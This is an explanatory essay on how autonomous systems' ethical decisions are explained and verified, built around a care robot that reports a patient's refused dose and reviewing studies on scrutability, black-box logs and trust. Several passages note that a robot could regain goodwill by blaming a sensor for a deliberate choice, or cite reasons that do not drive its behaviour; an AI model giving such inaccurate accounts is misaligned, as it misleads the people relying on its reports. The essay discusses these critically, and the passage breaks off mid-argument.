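# Explaining the ethical decisions of autonomous systems: what convinces people and what can be verified

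## Machines that make ethical decisions and the people who ask why

Machine ethics is the study, by computer scientists and philosophers, of how to build machines that treat people acceptably when no human directs each step. It covers driverless cars, care robots, weapons with automated targeting and software that gives advice. Some of the choices these systems make will harm or mislead people, expose a secret or override a refusal, and the people affected ask why. Psychologists have studied which answers people accept, while computer scientists have studied how to establish, by testing or formal proof, that a machine decides as its designers intended. The two groups seldom study the same thing. A patient may accept an answer that leaves out everything an inspector needs, yet be unable to understand an accurate record of the machine's reasoning.

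Much of the field's vocabulary comes from the philosopher James Moor. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), he defines an ethical impact agent as any machine whose actions do people good or harm, such as a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has safety or security built into its design, like a cash machine that checks the account before paying out. An explicit ethical agent represents ethical considerations and reasons about them when it chooses, so that it acts "from ethics, not merely according to ethics". A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, and the standard example is an adult human. Moor recommended that research aim for explicit agents because they raise real philosophical questions and researchers can build them without first settling whether machines can be conscious.

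Few machines that make ethical decisions exist. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) surveys the main ones. One, an "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons, checked each proposed use of lethal force against written prohibitions and obligations, and vetoed any that broke one. Another system simulated the next few moments so that a robot could leave its own task and intercept a person heading for danger.

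The border between implicit and explicit is less settled than Moor's list suggests. In *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018) object that complex machines are too opaque to classify by their inner workings, and they propose an external test. A machine is explicit if some theory of what it treats as ethical predicts its behaviour better than any rival theory, and if nobody can guarantee that it will always comply. Oddly, this means that a machine whose good conduct an engineer can prove counts as merely implicit. They classify the weapons governor as implicit, whereas Dennis and Fisher call it explicit. Their concern is partly legal, because a product that fails to do what its maker guaranteed is defective, while a machine that exercises judgement raises harder questions about liability. Moor's sense is more useful to someone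 who wants to know why a machine acted, because it depends on whether the machine contains any ethical considerations to report.

### A refused dose

In a hypothetical case, a care robot sees a patient refuse a dose of medication. It can keep the refusal private, which risks harm to the patient, or tell the nurse, which breaks the patient's confidence. The robot tells the nurse, and the patient asks why.

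The care robot works much like Ethan, a system for unmanned aircraft that Dennis and Fisher describe. A planner proposes courses of action and labels each with the ethical principles it would violate. A reasoning program then compares the options under an ethical policy, which ranks principles by how bad it is to violate each one. The planner labels silence "risk of harm" and telling "loss of privacy". The robot's policy ranks harm as worse, so the program chooses telling.

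Besides the ranking, the decision depends on the evidential reasoner, the component that turns sensor data or predictions into the facts a policy applies to. Here it had to establish that missing this dose was dangerous. If the patient had already taken the same tablet an hour earlier, the robot could follow its policy perfectly and still breach the patient's privacy needlessly. A plain ranking also doesn't account for degree, so a slight risk of harm outweighs a serious breach of privacy unless the designers write degrees into the principles.

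GenEth, another system in Dennis and Fisher's survey, does consider amounts. It scores two options on each ethical feature, calculates the differences, and applies a rule that determines which option is preferable for each combination of differences. In their illustration, an action that is much worse for privacy can still be preferable if the alternative is a little worse for patient safety, which is very nearly the care robot's dilemma. A learning procedure, not a programmer, derived the rule from professional ethicists' judgements on particular cases. But the rule is written down, so GenEth can cite it when explaining a choice.

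A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, has no line of code that places harm above privacy. It learns from enormous quantities of text and from further training on which answers to prefer, and what it has learned is stored in billions of numerical weights. It can still discuss the refused dose at length and may give excellent reasons. A hospital could put the ranking into the model's instructions, but the ranking would be one more piece of text for the model to respond to, and only measurement could show whether the model followed it every time. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) treats whether a model applies one ethical stance coherently as a research question separate from the merits of the stance. Moor allowed that a machine might acquire ethics through neural network training. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues would not call a learned system an explicit agent if nobody can formulate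 a theory of its ethical conduct. Whether a language model qualifies probably depends on whether the considerations it writes out are the ones that drive its choice, which is hard to establish.

Written rules also have drawbacks. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, point out that designers who use them must pick an ethical theory in advance, settle old philosophical disputes ad hoc and spell out every piece of common sense the machine will need. The approach suits narrow settings whose problems the designers can foresee. Learned systems handle unforeseen problems better but are much harder to certify. Their designers also choose an ethical theory, for example when they train a system to attend to consequences and ignore motives. One machine can use both methods. The care robot might use a learned component to recognise that the patient has refused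 the tablet and a written policy to decide how to respond.

### Who wants an answer, and for what

People tolerate a satnav that picks strange routes without explanation. Dennis and Fisher expect them to be much less tolerant of a system that violates someone's privacy and can't explain why, because privacy is a moral value for that person or their community. They argue this without survey evidence, but it fits the patient's question reasonably well.

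Charisi and colleagues distinguish four audiences for explanations, beginning with users. For robots in assisted living, they suggest a "Why did you do that?" button that makes the robot explain its last action, perhaps in synthesised speech. They also suggest letting users ask what the robot would do in a given situation, which it could answer using its internal simulation if it has one. Asking in advance might have mattered more to this patient, since an explanation after the nurse's visit cannot undo the disclosure.

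The nurse is also a user, with different worries. *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement* reports interviews with critical care nurses, who would accept robotic help only under supervision and with accountability to nurses. They were especially wary of robots giving medication, and one would not leave a patient alone with a robot. A nurse with that attitude wants to know whether the robot will report the next refusal and whether it will raise false alarms.

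Regulators have to decide whether the robot's ethics meet a standard before it is used on a ward, so they need its policy in a form they can read. Charisi and colleagues group accident investigators with regulators, but investigators work after something has gone wrong. If the robot had kept quiet and the patient had collapsed, they would want the sequence of internal states that led to its silence. Charisi and colleagues propose an "ethical black box" for this purpose, modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder.

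Lawyers, and ethicists who appear as expert witnesses, need the policy and the recorded data. They also need to understand the procedure that leads from one to the other, which manufacturers may regard as a trade secret.

The public is interested in whether hospitals should use such robots at all, not in one patient's tablet. Charisi and colleagues want citizens to know enough to lobby for or against having particular machines in their lives. They also say that a society that trusts a class of machines should accept some collective responsibility for their ethics, though few of the people affected are likely to have heard of this demand.

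### What "convincing" measures

Moor proposed that a robot could demonstrate its competence by giving reasons. If its justifications were at least as persuasive as those of good human decision-makers, observers would have inductive grounds to call it competent in that area. This proposal depends heavily on what "persuasive" means. To test whether a machine's answer convinces people, experimenters may ask them whether they agree with the decision, how much they blame the machine, or how much they trust it. They may also observe whether people then rely on it.

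Suppose the patient presses the button and the robot answers that missing the dose could have caused harm, and that it treats harm as worse than a loss of privacy. The patient might then agree that the nurse had to know and blame the robot less, but still stop relying on it and ask for a human to bring the tablets from now on.

In an experiment close to this case, the decision people found more morally acceptable earned less trust. Soares, Piçarra and colleagues (2023), in *Ethics 4.0*, gave 524 people, mostly Brazilian and Portuguese, a story set in 2035. A patient with no cognitive problems refuses an unpleasant medicine. Lena, a human nurse in some versions and a nursing robot in others, argues for taking it and then either respects the refusal or insists. On seven-point scales, respecting the refusal scored higher for moral acceptance (5.16 against 4.54), but insisting scored higher for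 trustworthiness (5.37 against 5.11). Neither result differed significantly between the human and robot versions.

The trust gap calls for some caution because it was small and appeared only when Lena had stressed the benefits of taking the medicine, not when she had stressed the harm of not taking it. Earlier studies by Laakasuo and colleagues, in which the alternative to respecting the patient's refusal was forced medication, found no such gap. The acceptance score also measures more than agreement, since some of its 16 items were about whether Lena was nice or sympathetic. In addition, Lena overrules the patient, whereas the care robot only reports. Even so, a researcher who had measured only acceptance would have drawn the wrong conclusion about trust.

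How much people blame a decision-maker does not depend simply on whether they agree with the decision. Soares and colleagues measured the related judgement of moral responsibility. Readers assigned more of it to the human Lena (4.44) than to the robot (3.30), and her decision made no difference to her rating. Soares and colleagues also summarise a runaway-trolley experiment in which Malle and colleagues measured blame itself. People generally thought it permissible for a human to sacrifice one person to save four, yet they blamed the human more for doing so than for standing by. The patient could likewise think it permissible to tell the nurse and still resent it, or blame whoever wrote the policy instead.

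Accepting a decision is also different from accepting who made it. Bigman and Gray, in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), asked people how permissible it was for a human driver or a computer program to make life-and-death decisions on the road. The human scored 4.33 on a five-point scale and the program 2.80. In later studies with medical and military stories, people preferred a human decision-maker even when the decision turned out well. The studies predate the everyday use of chatbots, and attitudes may have softened since.

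More recent evidence suggests that some reluctance remains, at least about letting machines act. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) used a values questionnaire to build three AI advisers for each of 121 participants and had them respond to eight everyday dilemmas. One adviser recommended the option that the participant's values favoured, for reasons drawn from those values. Another recommended the same option for reasons the participant ranked lower. The third argued from the participant's own values for the opposite option, and people chose to consult it 40% of the time, where chance would give a third. That preference weakened on new tasks. Participants rejected all three advisers in 12% of choices about whom to consult and 38% of choices about which adviser should act on their behalf. The tasks were hypothetical, and the "favoured" option came from the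 questionnaire, so it may not always have been what the participant would have done. The rise in refusals is still large, and it is relevant to the care robot, which acts without being consulted first.

To measure reliance, researchers have to look at behaviour. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) had people spend time with a home companion robot that either worked properly or made obvious mistakes. People reported less trust in the faulty robot but were just as willing to carry out its peculiar requests, including ones that would damage property or invade someone's privacy. They may have complied partly out of politeness toward the experimenter. But students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), who were not in a staged task, also trusted AI answers less than those of human experts, yet relied more on the AI, partly because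 asking it is socially easier.

Researchers use "trust" in different ways, which makes these results harder to compare. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, describe trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour, but some researchers call the behaviour "demonstrated trust". *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) measures trust through behaviour because questionnaires about trust are prone to bias and misreading. A claim that explanations "increase trust" can therefore mean that people reported more trust on a questionnaire or that they followed more of the machine's advice.

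People's trust in a machine does not show that the machine deserves it. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system, and trustworthiness is whether the system merits that reliance. Charisi and colleagues warn that a robot can appear experienced or sympathetic, and that marketing can exaggerate what it does, so that people trust it more than they should. Raees and Papangelis argue for measuring whether people can tell good advice from bad and act accordingly. Among the 22 studies they reviewed, seven reported that an intervention improved this ability, five reported that it reduced the ability, and six found no clear effect. The ability is even harder to measure for ethical decisions, because there is often no agreed answer to judge the advice against.

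Some of what the care robot does can be judged right or wrong. If its evidential reasoner wrongly reports danger in one refusal out of three, a kind, well-phrased reply may win the patient's trust while the robot goes on disclosing harmless refusals. With an accurate reasoner, the robot would do its job well, but the patient might still distrust it. Whether the robot deserves trust also depends on what each person relies on it for. A nurse could count on a robot with an accurate reasoner to report dangerous refusals, but a patient who wants a confidant cannot rely on it, and the hospital ought to say so before the first dose.

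## Scrutability: how a decision is opened to inspection

Scrutability is the degree to which a person can find out how and why a system reached a decision. Dennis and Fisher value it because people need to predict what a machine will do and diagnose its errors. They describe three forms. An inspector can read the care robot's rules before it goes on the ward, the patient can ask for its reasons after it has told the nurse, and an accident investigator can rebuild the decision from a log. Most of the research concerns machines with written rules, not language models.

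### Reading the rules beforehand

The care robot's policy is a single line stating that harm is worse than loss of privacy. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) prints the much longer rules of an eldercare robot that brings patients their medicine and can report a refusal. The robot uses a principle learned from ethicists' judgements by GenEth, a system the two Andersons built. The principle covers seven duties, such as minimising harm and respecting autonomy, and has ten clauses. Each clause compares two actions and sets a minimum for every duty, which is how much better the first action must score than the second, or how much worse it may score. The first action is preferable if it meets all the minimums in at least one clause. GenEth starts with minimums so low that any action passes, then raises them until no clause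 approves an action that the ethicists had judged worse.

An inspector can check such a principle line by line and still miss what it commits the robot to. When a patient refuses medicine, one clause settles most of the comparisons between actions. It requires an action to be at least one point better at minimising harm, and its minimum for autonomy is −4. Scores run from −2 to 2, so two actions can never differ by more than four points and the minimum rules nothing out. The clause therefore accepts any loss of autonomy in return for one point less harm. A hospital that takes the right to refuse treatment seriously would want to know this before buying the robot.

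### Asking for reasons afterwards

GenEth explains a choice by citing the two options' scores and the clause that ranks one above the other. Suppose the care robot scores telling the nurse 1 for preventing harm and −1 for privacy, and scores silence −1 and 0. Suppose also that, under one clause of its principle, an action is preferable if it is at least one point better on harm and at most two points worse on privacy. The robot could then answer, "Telling the nurse was two points better at preventing harm and one point worse for privacy, which my principle allows."

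The patient may well want to know why silence scored −1 for harm, which is harder to find out. The eldercare robot's scores come from a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the situation. Its makers derived the tree from examples supplied by the project's ethicist. Liao and colleagues concede that the existing robot could not explain why it acted, because much of the relevant knowledge was only implicit in the program.

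A BDI agent, a program that chooses actions from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, can give an answer that sounds less like arithmetic. *The "Why did you do that?" Button* (Koeman, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) describes a prototype of the button that Charisi and colleagues had suggested. As the agent runs, the software records each new belief, each goal, each check on whether a plan applies and each plan selected. When a user asks about an action, the software traces it back to the plan that contained it, then finds the event that triggered the plan and the beliefs that made it applicable. A dictionary written for the application translates the program's symbols into English.

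The care robot might say, "I told the nurse because I had selected a plan that includes telling the nurse. I selected it because you refused the dose and I believed that missing it was dangerous." The patient could then ask where that belief came from, but if it came from outside the program, the only explanation would be that the robot perceived it. A patient who had taken the tablet an hour earlier would learn which belief was wrong, but not how the evidential reasoner produced it.

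Koeman and colleagues tried the prototype on tutorial programs and on one that guides an unmanned aircraft around oil rigs. The developers of the aircraft program thought its expert operators would find the answers useful, but this feedback was informal and didn't come from the operators. The prototype also can't explain why a robot did *not* do something, and this patient's question probably means "Why didn't you keep it to yourself?"

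Contrastive explanations answer the question "Why this and not that?" Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021) demonstrate them in *Explaining in Time* with a simulated shopping robot. The robot must leave the shop with as many items as possible, but never with anything unpaid for. The rule against theft has strict priority, so no number of extra items could justify breaking it. The robot can afford a pair of glasses or a watch, but not both, and it buys the glasses.

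A user then asks why the robot did not leave with both items. The software checks that the question's premise is true, then whether any course of action would have produced the alternative. If so, it finds the one that breaks the robot's rules least and compares it with what the robot did. In this case, the robot could have left with both items, but only by stealing one.

Using the same method, the care robot would reply: "I could have kept your refusal private, but that would have put you at risk, and under my rules that is worse than breaking a confidence." The patient might then ask why it didn't talk to them first. If the designers had not given the robot that option, the software would class it as impossible, and the software cannot yet explain why something is impossible. The robot would tell the patient that it could not have talked to them first, without explaining that nobody had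 thought to give it that option.

Arnold and colleagues insist that an explanation must reflect the norms that actually guide the robot. If nothing in a robot's program represents helping, they consider it "crass and manipulative" for the robot to say that it was only trying to help. Their own robot meets this standard because the rules it cites are the rules its planner uses. A user can also ask what the robot would have done if a rule had not applied, and then make that change permanent. A hospital would have to decide whether to let patients do this. The method assumes that the robot has complete and accurate information about its surroundings and that every action has a certain outcome, which are strong assumptions for a hospital ward. The robot can also process only questions phrased in particular forms.

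*Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (Krarup, Lindner and colleagues, 2022) lets the user choose the ethical principle as well as the alternative. The software adds the alternative to the robot's planning problem as a constraint, solves the problem again, and compares the new plan with the original. Under the "do-no-harm" principle, a plan is permissible if it does not itself cause anything bad. The care robot would then have to report that staying silent was permissible, because the refusal, not the robot, would have caused the harm. It would also have to report that telling the nurse was impermissible, because doing so caused the loss of privacy. A patient could learn from this that the robot's decision depended on a choice of principle that can be disputed.

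Liao and colleagues' own robot gave no explanations, so they add them using formal argumentation, a branch of logic that represents a decision as a contest between arguments. In their worked example, which is close to the refused dose case, the robot has reminded the patient, the patient has refused the medicine, and the battery is full. The table gives the scores of the four actions that satisfy at least one duty, omitting duties on which all four score zero.

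| Action | Stay ready | Minimise harm | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the patient that it will notify an overseer | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify the overseer | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Go back to wait for a task | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Charge the battery | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Each action has an argument in its favour, and one argument defeats another when a clause of the principle ranks its action higher. Warning defeats notifying because it intrudes less on the patient's autonomy. Both defeat going back to wait because they do more to prevent harm. The robot therefore warns, since nothing defeats that action. It explains why it rejected an action by naming the action that defeated it and the clause responsible, leaving out any duty on which the two actions score equally.

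The care robot cannot warn first. Without the warning in the table, notifying wins, and the robot could give much the same explanation: "The argument for telling the nurse defeated the argument for keeping quiet, because telling the nurse prevents harm and my principle ranks preventing harm above your privacy. Nothing defeated the argument for telling."

The same method can settle disputes about facts. In another example, the robot's sensors report that the battery is both full and low. A further report that the battery is faulty defeats the "full" reading but not the "low" one. A care robot could likewise set "the patient has missed a dose" against "the patient took this tablet an hour ago", exposing the kind of mistake that tracing a belief does not explain.

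### Rebuilding a decision from a log

Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, offer a draft standard for the recorder an investigator would use. It stores time-stamped sensor readings, motor commands and decisions. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so recording cannot affect what the robot does. They would ideally have it store the reasons for decisions too, but the draft makes the field for a decision and its reason optional, along with nearly all the other operational data. Charisi and colleagues had called the internal states of the ethical reasoning crucial. Under the draft, a care robot could comply by recording its battery level but not why it went to the nurse. New records also overwrite the oldest when the storage is full, so the evidence may be gone if a patient complains late.

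Winfield and colleagues suggest that the recorder could also supply answers for a "why" button. They acknowledge that this would break the one-way rule, because the robot would have to read its own recorder.

Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, built a working version that does store reasons. They used two small humanoid robots, one of which stood in for a human and walked towards a danger. The other simulated the results of several possible movements and chose between them under a version of Asimov's laws of robotics, which put human safety first. They used these laws because they are familiar, not as a recommendation. The recorder stored the robot's beliefs, its options and their scores, the rule it applied, and the comparisons that determined its choice.

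The researchers could reconstruct the robot's choice from the log of one trial. The robot had considered five destinations, three of which would have let the "human" get too close to the danger. Of the other two, it chose the one that was safer for itself. An earlier version had combined all the scores into a single number, which made its decisions much harder to follow.

A comparable log for the care robot would record its belief that missing the dose was dangerous, the label on each option, the ranking and the choice. An investigator could then tell whether the robot had a bad policy or had applied a good one to false beliefs.

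Bremner and colleagues read the log of a robot they had built. Outsiders have a harder task, and researchers have begun to stage accidents to test how well they do it. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024), volunteers acted out an accident to someone wearing a robotic exoskeleton. Other volunteers interviewed the wearer and the witnesses and studied the recorder's log. RoboTIPS, the project behind the exercise, reports that investigators in its pilot correctly worked out the robot's part in the accident. This is encouraging, but investigators who can also interview witnesses might sometimes succeed without the log.

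### Predicting the next decision

People can like an explanation without learning anything from it, so a stricter test is whether they can identify the principle the robot followed or predict what it will do in a new case.

Krarup and colleagues tested prediction with 300 people recruited online, and analysed 245 after excluding those who finished implausibly fast or took more than half an hour. The average age was 27, and about two-thirds were men. Everyone read the trolley problem, in which a man can pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, and then a robot's judgement of the case, with a reason drawn from one of three principles. The utilitarian robot permitted pulling the lever because saving five lives is better than saving one. The deontological robot permitted it because pulling a lever is not inherently bad. The do-no-harm robot forbade it because the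 man would cause a death. Three of the six groups also read the robot's judgement of doing nothing.

Participants next read about a man who can save five people only by pushing someone off a bridge. They rated, on a five-point scale, how likely the robot was to reach each of four judgements: pushing is ethical, refraining is ethical, both are, and neither is. The principle they had read about affected the pattern of ratings (F(6, 944) = 33.5, p < 0.0001). Participants who had read the utilitarian reason thought the robot more likely to approve of pushing, and less likely to approve of refraining, than those who had read either of the other reasons. They can't simply have carried over the robot's verdict on the lever, since the utilitarian and deontological robots had given the same verdict. Adding the alternative made no significant difference, perhaps because people work out the contrast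 for themselves.

This is good evidence that a one-sentence reason can change what people expect of a robot, but weaker evidence that they understood the robot. Krarup and colleagues report shifts in average ratings, not how many people predicted correctly, and an average can move the right way while many individuals are still wrong. They also did not ask anyone to name the principle. Every group read an explanation, so the size of the improvement over guesswork is unknown.

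A prediction test could catch a fault in the care robot's most natural explanation. A patient who is told that the robot treats harm as worse than a loss of privacy might reasonably expect it to keep quiet about a skipped vitamin pill. But the robot's ranking ignores the degree of harm, so it will tell the nurse if the evidential reasoner reports any risk at all. A satisfaction survey would miss this error, because the patient could be quite satisfied with the explanation and still be wrong about what the robot will do after the next refusal.

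### What happens as the rules multiply

Dennis and Fisher grant that a BDI agent's logical derivations can be hard to follow, but add that they are "designed to mimic an account of human reasoning". Bremner and colleagues likewise want a robot's deductions to be explainable in much the way that people justify their own actions. Both statements describe what the designers intend, and whether people find the results readable would have to be tested. Liao and colleagues think that a trace of deductive reasoning will always be opaque to some people and that arguments may work better, though they do not test this with users either.

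The raw records don't much resemble human reasoning. Koeman and colleagues print a sample log in which the software takes seven entries to select, confirm and process the goal of holding some rubble, before the robot has lifted anything. Their explanations are readable because they omit most of this detail. They stop at the reason for selecting a plan unless the user asks for more, and they leave out the success of earlier steps because the researchers expect users not to regard it as part of an explanation. That seems sensible, but it means the readability comes largely from the designers' editing and only partly from the logic.

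Editing matters more as the number of rules grows. Even the "fairly simple" GenEth case that Dennis and Fisher cite divides the possible comparisons into 13 regions. The eldercare robot has ten clauses, each setting a minimum for each of seven duties, which makes 70 minimums. Its six actions form 15 pairs, and its ten yes-or-no perceptions allow up to 1,024 situations, although some could never occur. Few patients, and probably few inspectors, could keep all of this in mind.

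The answer to any single question can stay short, because it only needs to cite the clause that decided the matter, but the robot's behavior becomes harder to predict. A patient who hears that the eldercare robot chose a warning because it intrudes less on autonomy might expect the robot to keep choosing warnings. In fact, if the patient does not respond to the warning, the robot notifies the overseer. The explanation was accurate, but it covered one comparison in one situation. Krarup and colleagues gave each of their robots a single principle that fits in a sentence, which makes prediction about as easy as it can be. A harder test of the claim that derivations are readable would give people one answer from the ten-clause robot and ask them what it will do next.

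## Explanation and justification: which of them restores trust

A patient who asks the care robot why it told the nurse may want information, in which case the robot needs to give an explanation of why it acted as it did. But the patient may be making a complaint, and then the robot needs to give a justification, which says why telling the nurse was right and names the norm or value this upheld. Explanation and justification are easy to confuse because a robot with written ethical rules can often give both in one sentence.

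### Motivating and normative reasons

Philosophers describe the difference in terms of reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, a normative reason is roughly one that favours an action in the judgement of a well-informed, impartial observer. A motivating reason is one that the person acting takes to favour the action and is guided by. People can have either without the other. In *Reasons and motivation*, Derek Parfit (1997) imagines jumping into a canal because of a false belief. The belief gives him a motivating reason, but he only thinks he has a normative one. If the canal is frozen and he hasn't noticed, he also has a normative reason not to jump, but it cannot motivate him.

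A care robot has no motives in the ordinary sense, but whatever in its program led it to tell the nurse can count as its motivating reason. Its explanation might be, "I told the nurse because you refused the tablet and my data marked it as dangerous to miss." Its justification might be, "Telling the nurse was right because missing this dose could have seriously harmed you, and preventing that matters more than keeping one refusal private."

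The explanation can be true when the justification is false, and vice versa. If the patient had taken the same tablet an hour earlier, the explanation would still be accurate, but the justification would fail because there was no danger. If a programming mistake made the robot report every refusal after nine in the evening, and one of those refusals happened to be dangerous, the justification would be sound but would not explain why the robot went to the nurse. The two coincide only when the reason that favours the act also caused it.

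### Naming the norm

The largest body of evidence favours justification. Phillips and Malle (2025), in *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement*, note that norms conflict, so a robot that keeps one will sometimes have to break another, and some people will disapprove whatever it does. In their three experiments with 3,596 participants, justifications reduced moral disapproval and restored ratings of the robot's trustworthiness more than explanations alone did, even when participants thought the robot had done the wrong thing.

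Phillips and Malle conclude that people blame the robot for the particular act but consider it generally competent to make trustworthy decisions. The patient could likewise still think that the robot should have kept quiet, but learn from its justification that it takes both safety and privacy into account, which would give the patient some reason to expect sensible behaviour on other occasions. An explanation that mentions only a refused tablet and an entry in the data gives the patient much less reason to expect this.

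By their definition, a justification includes both why the agent acted and which norms and values the action upheld. The finding therefore probably shows the benefit of adding a norm to an explanation, rather than of replacing an explanation with a justification. It is also based on ratings of trustworthiness, not on whether people go on to rely on the robot.

When a robot refuses an order, people also want to hear which norm the order would violate. Hanson, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, showed 97 Americans videos in which someone asks a small humanoid robot to do something unpleasant to a sleeping woman. The requests, all difficult for the robot, ranged from pushing an empty cup onto her to throwing hot coffee at her. Participants compared four refusals, which cited the wrongness of the act, the robot's physical limits, both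 or neither. Of 291 choices, 132 went to wrongness alone, 126 to both, 20 to neither and 13 to physical limits alone. The seriousness of the request made no difference.

Hanson and colleagues had told participants about the robot's limits beforehand, so an answer that repeated them may have seemed redundant. They measured which answer people preferred, not how much they trusted the robot, and a robot that refuses such an order has harmed nobody. Still, the participants' comments help explain why norms matter to them. One wrote that the robot's "ability to throw things should not be the decisive factor". A robot that mentions only its weak arms implies that a stronger robot would have obeyed. This participant wanted the robot to refuse because the act was wrong, so the normative reason had to be its motivating reason too.

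### Accounts that did not restore trust

People may be harder to win over when a robot has put them in danger. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025), 44 students, mostly Dutch, carried out two simulated military missions with a virtual partner that led the way and warned of explosives. The partner was a human soldier for half the students and a four-legged robot for the rest. In each mission an explosion went off a few metres ahead, and the partner then accounted for it. In one mission it described an error ("My sensor was too weak to detect the explosive") and in the other a choice ("I advised you to take the quickest route because we had to keep moving"). Both times it acknowledged that it had put the student in danger.

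The students rated three aspects of the partner's trustworthiness on five-point scales: ability (its competence), benevolence (whether it had their interests at heart), and integrity (whether it followed principles they found acceptable).

| Partner's account | Aspect rated | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
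| Error | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Admitting an error improved all three ratings, but describing a choice improved only the ability rating. When the choice was described, the benevolence rating fell by another half point. The results were similar for the soldier and the robot.

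The care robot also made a choice, but this result may be less discouraging for it than it looks, because the military partner came closer to explaining its choice than to justifying it. The partner said that time was short, but not what the time was needed for or why speed mattered more than the student's safety. It might have done better by saying that a delay would have endangered other soldiers. However, the students knew that speed was one of the mission's goals, so they could have worked out a justification themselves, and their ratings of the partner's benevolence still fell. Kox and colleagues attribute the fall to the partner putting the mission ahead of the individual. The care robot has an advantage here because it broke the patient's confidence for the patient's own sake.

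The results also give manufacturers an awkward incentive, because a robot that chose to disclose a secret could apparently win back more goodwill by blaming a sensor. Part of the benefit may have come from the partner's statement that it had failed to advise the student correctly, which sounds like an apology. Some students also blamed the sensor rather than the partner, even when the partner was a robot and the sensor was part of it.

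A lasting loss of trust is not always a failure. Kox and colleagues point out that people who learn a partner's priorities can adjust their trust to match. For example, a patient who values confidentiality over safety should confide less in a care robot after learning from its honest justification that it puts safety first.

Stating a norm in general terms seems to do little for trust. Banks and Koban (2021), in *Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots' (Im)Moral Behaviors*, showed 410 Americans videos of an android that announced the main rule it lived by. Depending on the group, the rule was to do whatever helped itself, helped others, was logical, was good or was normal. The android then described seven morally ambiguous things it had done, such as cheating at trivia to get even with a competitor who was cheating. Its trustworthiness ratings did not differ significantly between the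 five rules (p = 0.531), and neither did the proportion of people who said they trusted it. A smaller experiment, with 76 students in the same room as the android, also found no effect on trust ratings.

Every participant heard a rule, so these experiments compare rules but cannot show whether giving a rule is better than giving none. The android stated its rule before describing its actions and never applied the rule to them. About a third of the online participants picked a different rule from the one the android had stated when they were asked straight afterwards how it made decisions. Banks and Koban suspect that people's existing ideas about robots outweighed one brief statement, and that people may not regard a robot as a credible source on its own behaviour.

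One of their results suggests that stating a norm can even backfire. In one story, the android harmed someone to protect its friends. People who had heard it promise to help others rated this act 3.30 out of 7 for goodness on average, compared with 4.30 among those who had heard it promise to be logical. The five groups differed significantly overall, but no two groups differed significantly from each other, so the evidence is weak. A hospital that advertises its robot's commitment to privacy might still want to consider this possibility.

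Timing matters too. In *Trustworthy Conflict Resolution in Human-Robot Interactions*, Welzel, Wohlrab and Obaid (2025) seated 20 people inside a line of red tape and told them that no robot should cross it. While they worked on a puzzle, a humanoid robot 1.2 metres tall had to cross the line to scan their progress. Each person experienced all four combinations of the robot asking permission or not and explaining itself or not. Asking permission beforehand had a large effect on trust (p < 0.001), while explaining had no significant effect (p = 0.491).

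Twenty people are too few to rule out a modest benefit from explanation. The explanation was also weak, because the robot said that it needed information for its next task, which gave the person no reason to welcome the crossing. When it crossed without asking, it explained only afterwards. One participant said that the explanation eased the discomfort but did not make the behaviour acceptable. Another thought that the robot should explain before crossing or not at all, and that explaining beforehand could increase trust even if the robot then crossed anyway.

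The care robot could follow this advice by saying, "I'm going to tell the nurse, because missing this dose could seriously harm you." It could also ask permission, but a patient who has just refused a tablet may well refuse that too, and the robot would still have to decide whether to tell the nurse.

People may also rate a machine highly even when it gives no justifications. In *Trusting the Moral Judgments of a Robot* (Momen, De Visser and colleagues, 2023), people questioned Delphi, an AI system trained to answer moral questions, through either a humanlike robot or a web page. They rated its moral competence and trustworthiness highly, but they also found it lacking because it couldn't justify its judgements, and they had little intention of relying on such a system in future. The missing justifications may have caused that reluctance, but the study didn't include a version of Delphi that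 gave them. The study also didn't test whether justifications restore trust, since Delphi only offered opinions and nobody had lost trust in it.

These findings conflict less than they appear to. The most important difference is probably whether the machine connected a norm to its particular action. Phillips and Malle tested justifications that did, but the military partner mentioned a deadline, the robot at the red line mentioned its task, and the android recited a rule without applying it. Another difference is that Phillips and Malle describe their participants as observers, while the students in the simulation had an explosion go off in front of them. A patient whose secret the robot has disclosed is in a position closer to that of the students. A useful experiment would have a robot wrong the participants themselves, then give some of them an explanation and others the same explanation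 with a norm added.

### The case for trusting without an explanation

If justifications do more for trust than explanations, perhaps some machines need not explain themselves at all. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, argue for roughly this conclusion. They are concerned with whether a system deserves trust, not with how people rate it, and mainly with learned models too complex for anyone to follow. Their argument has five premises:

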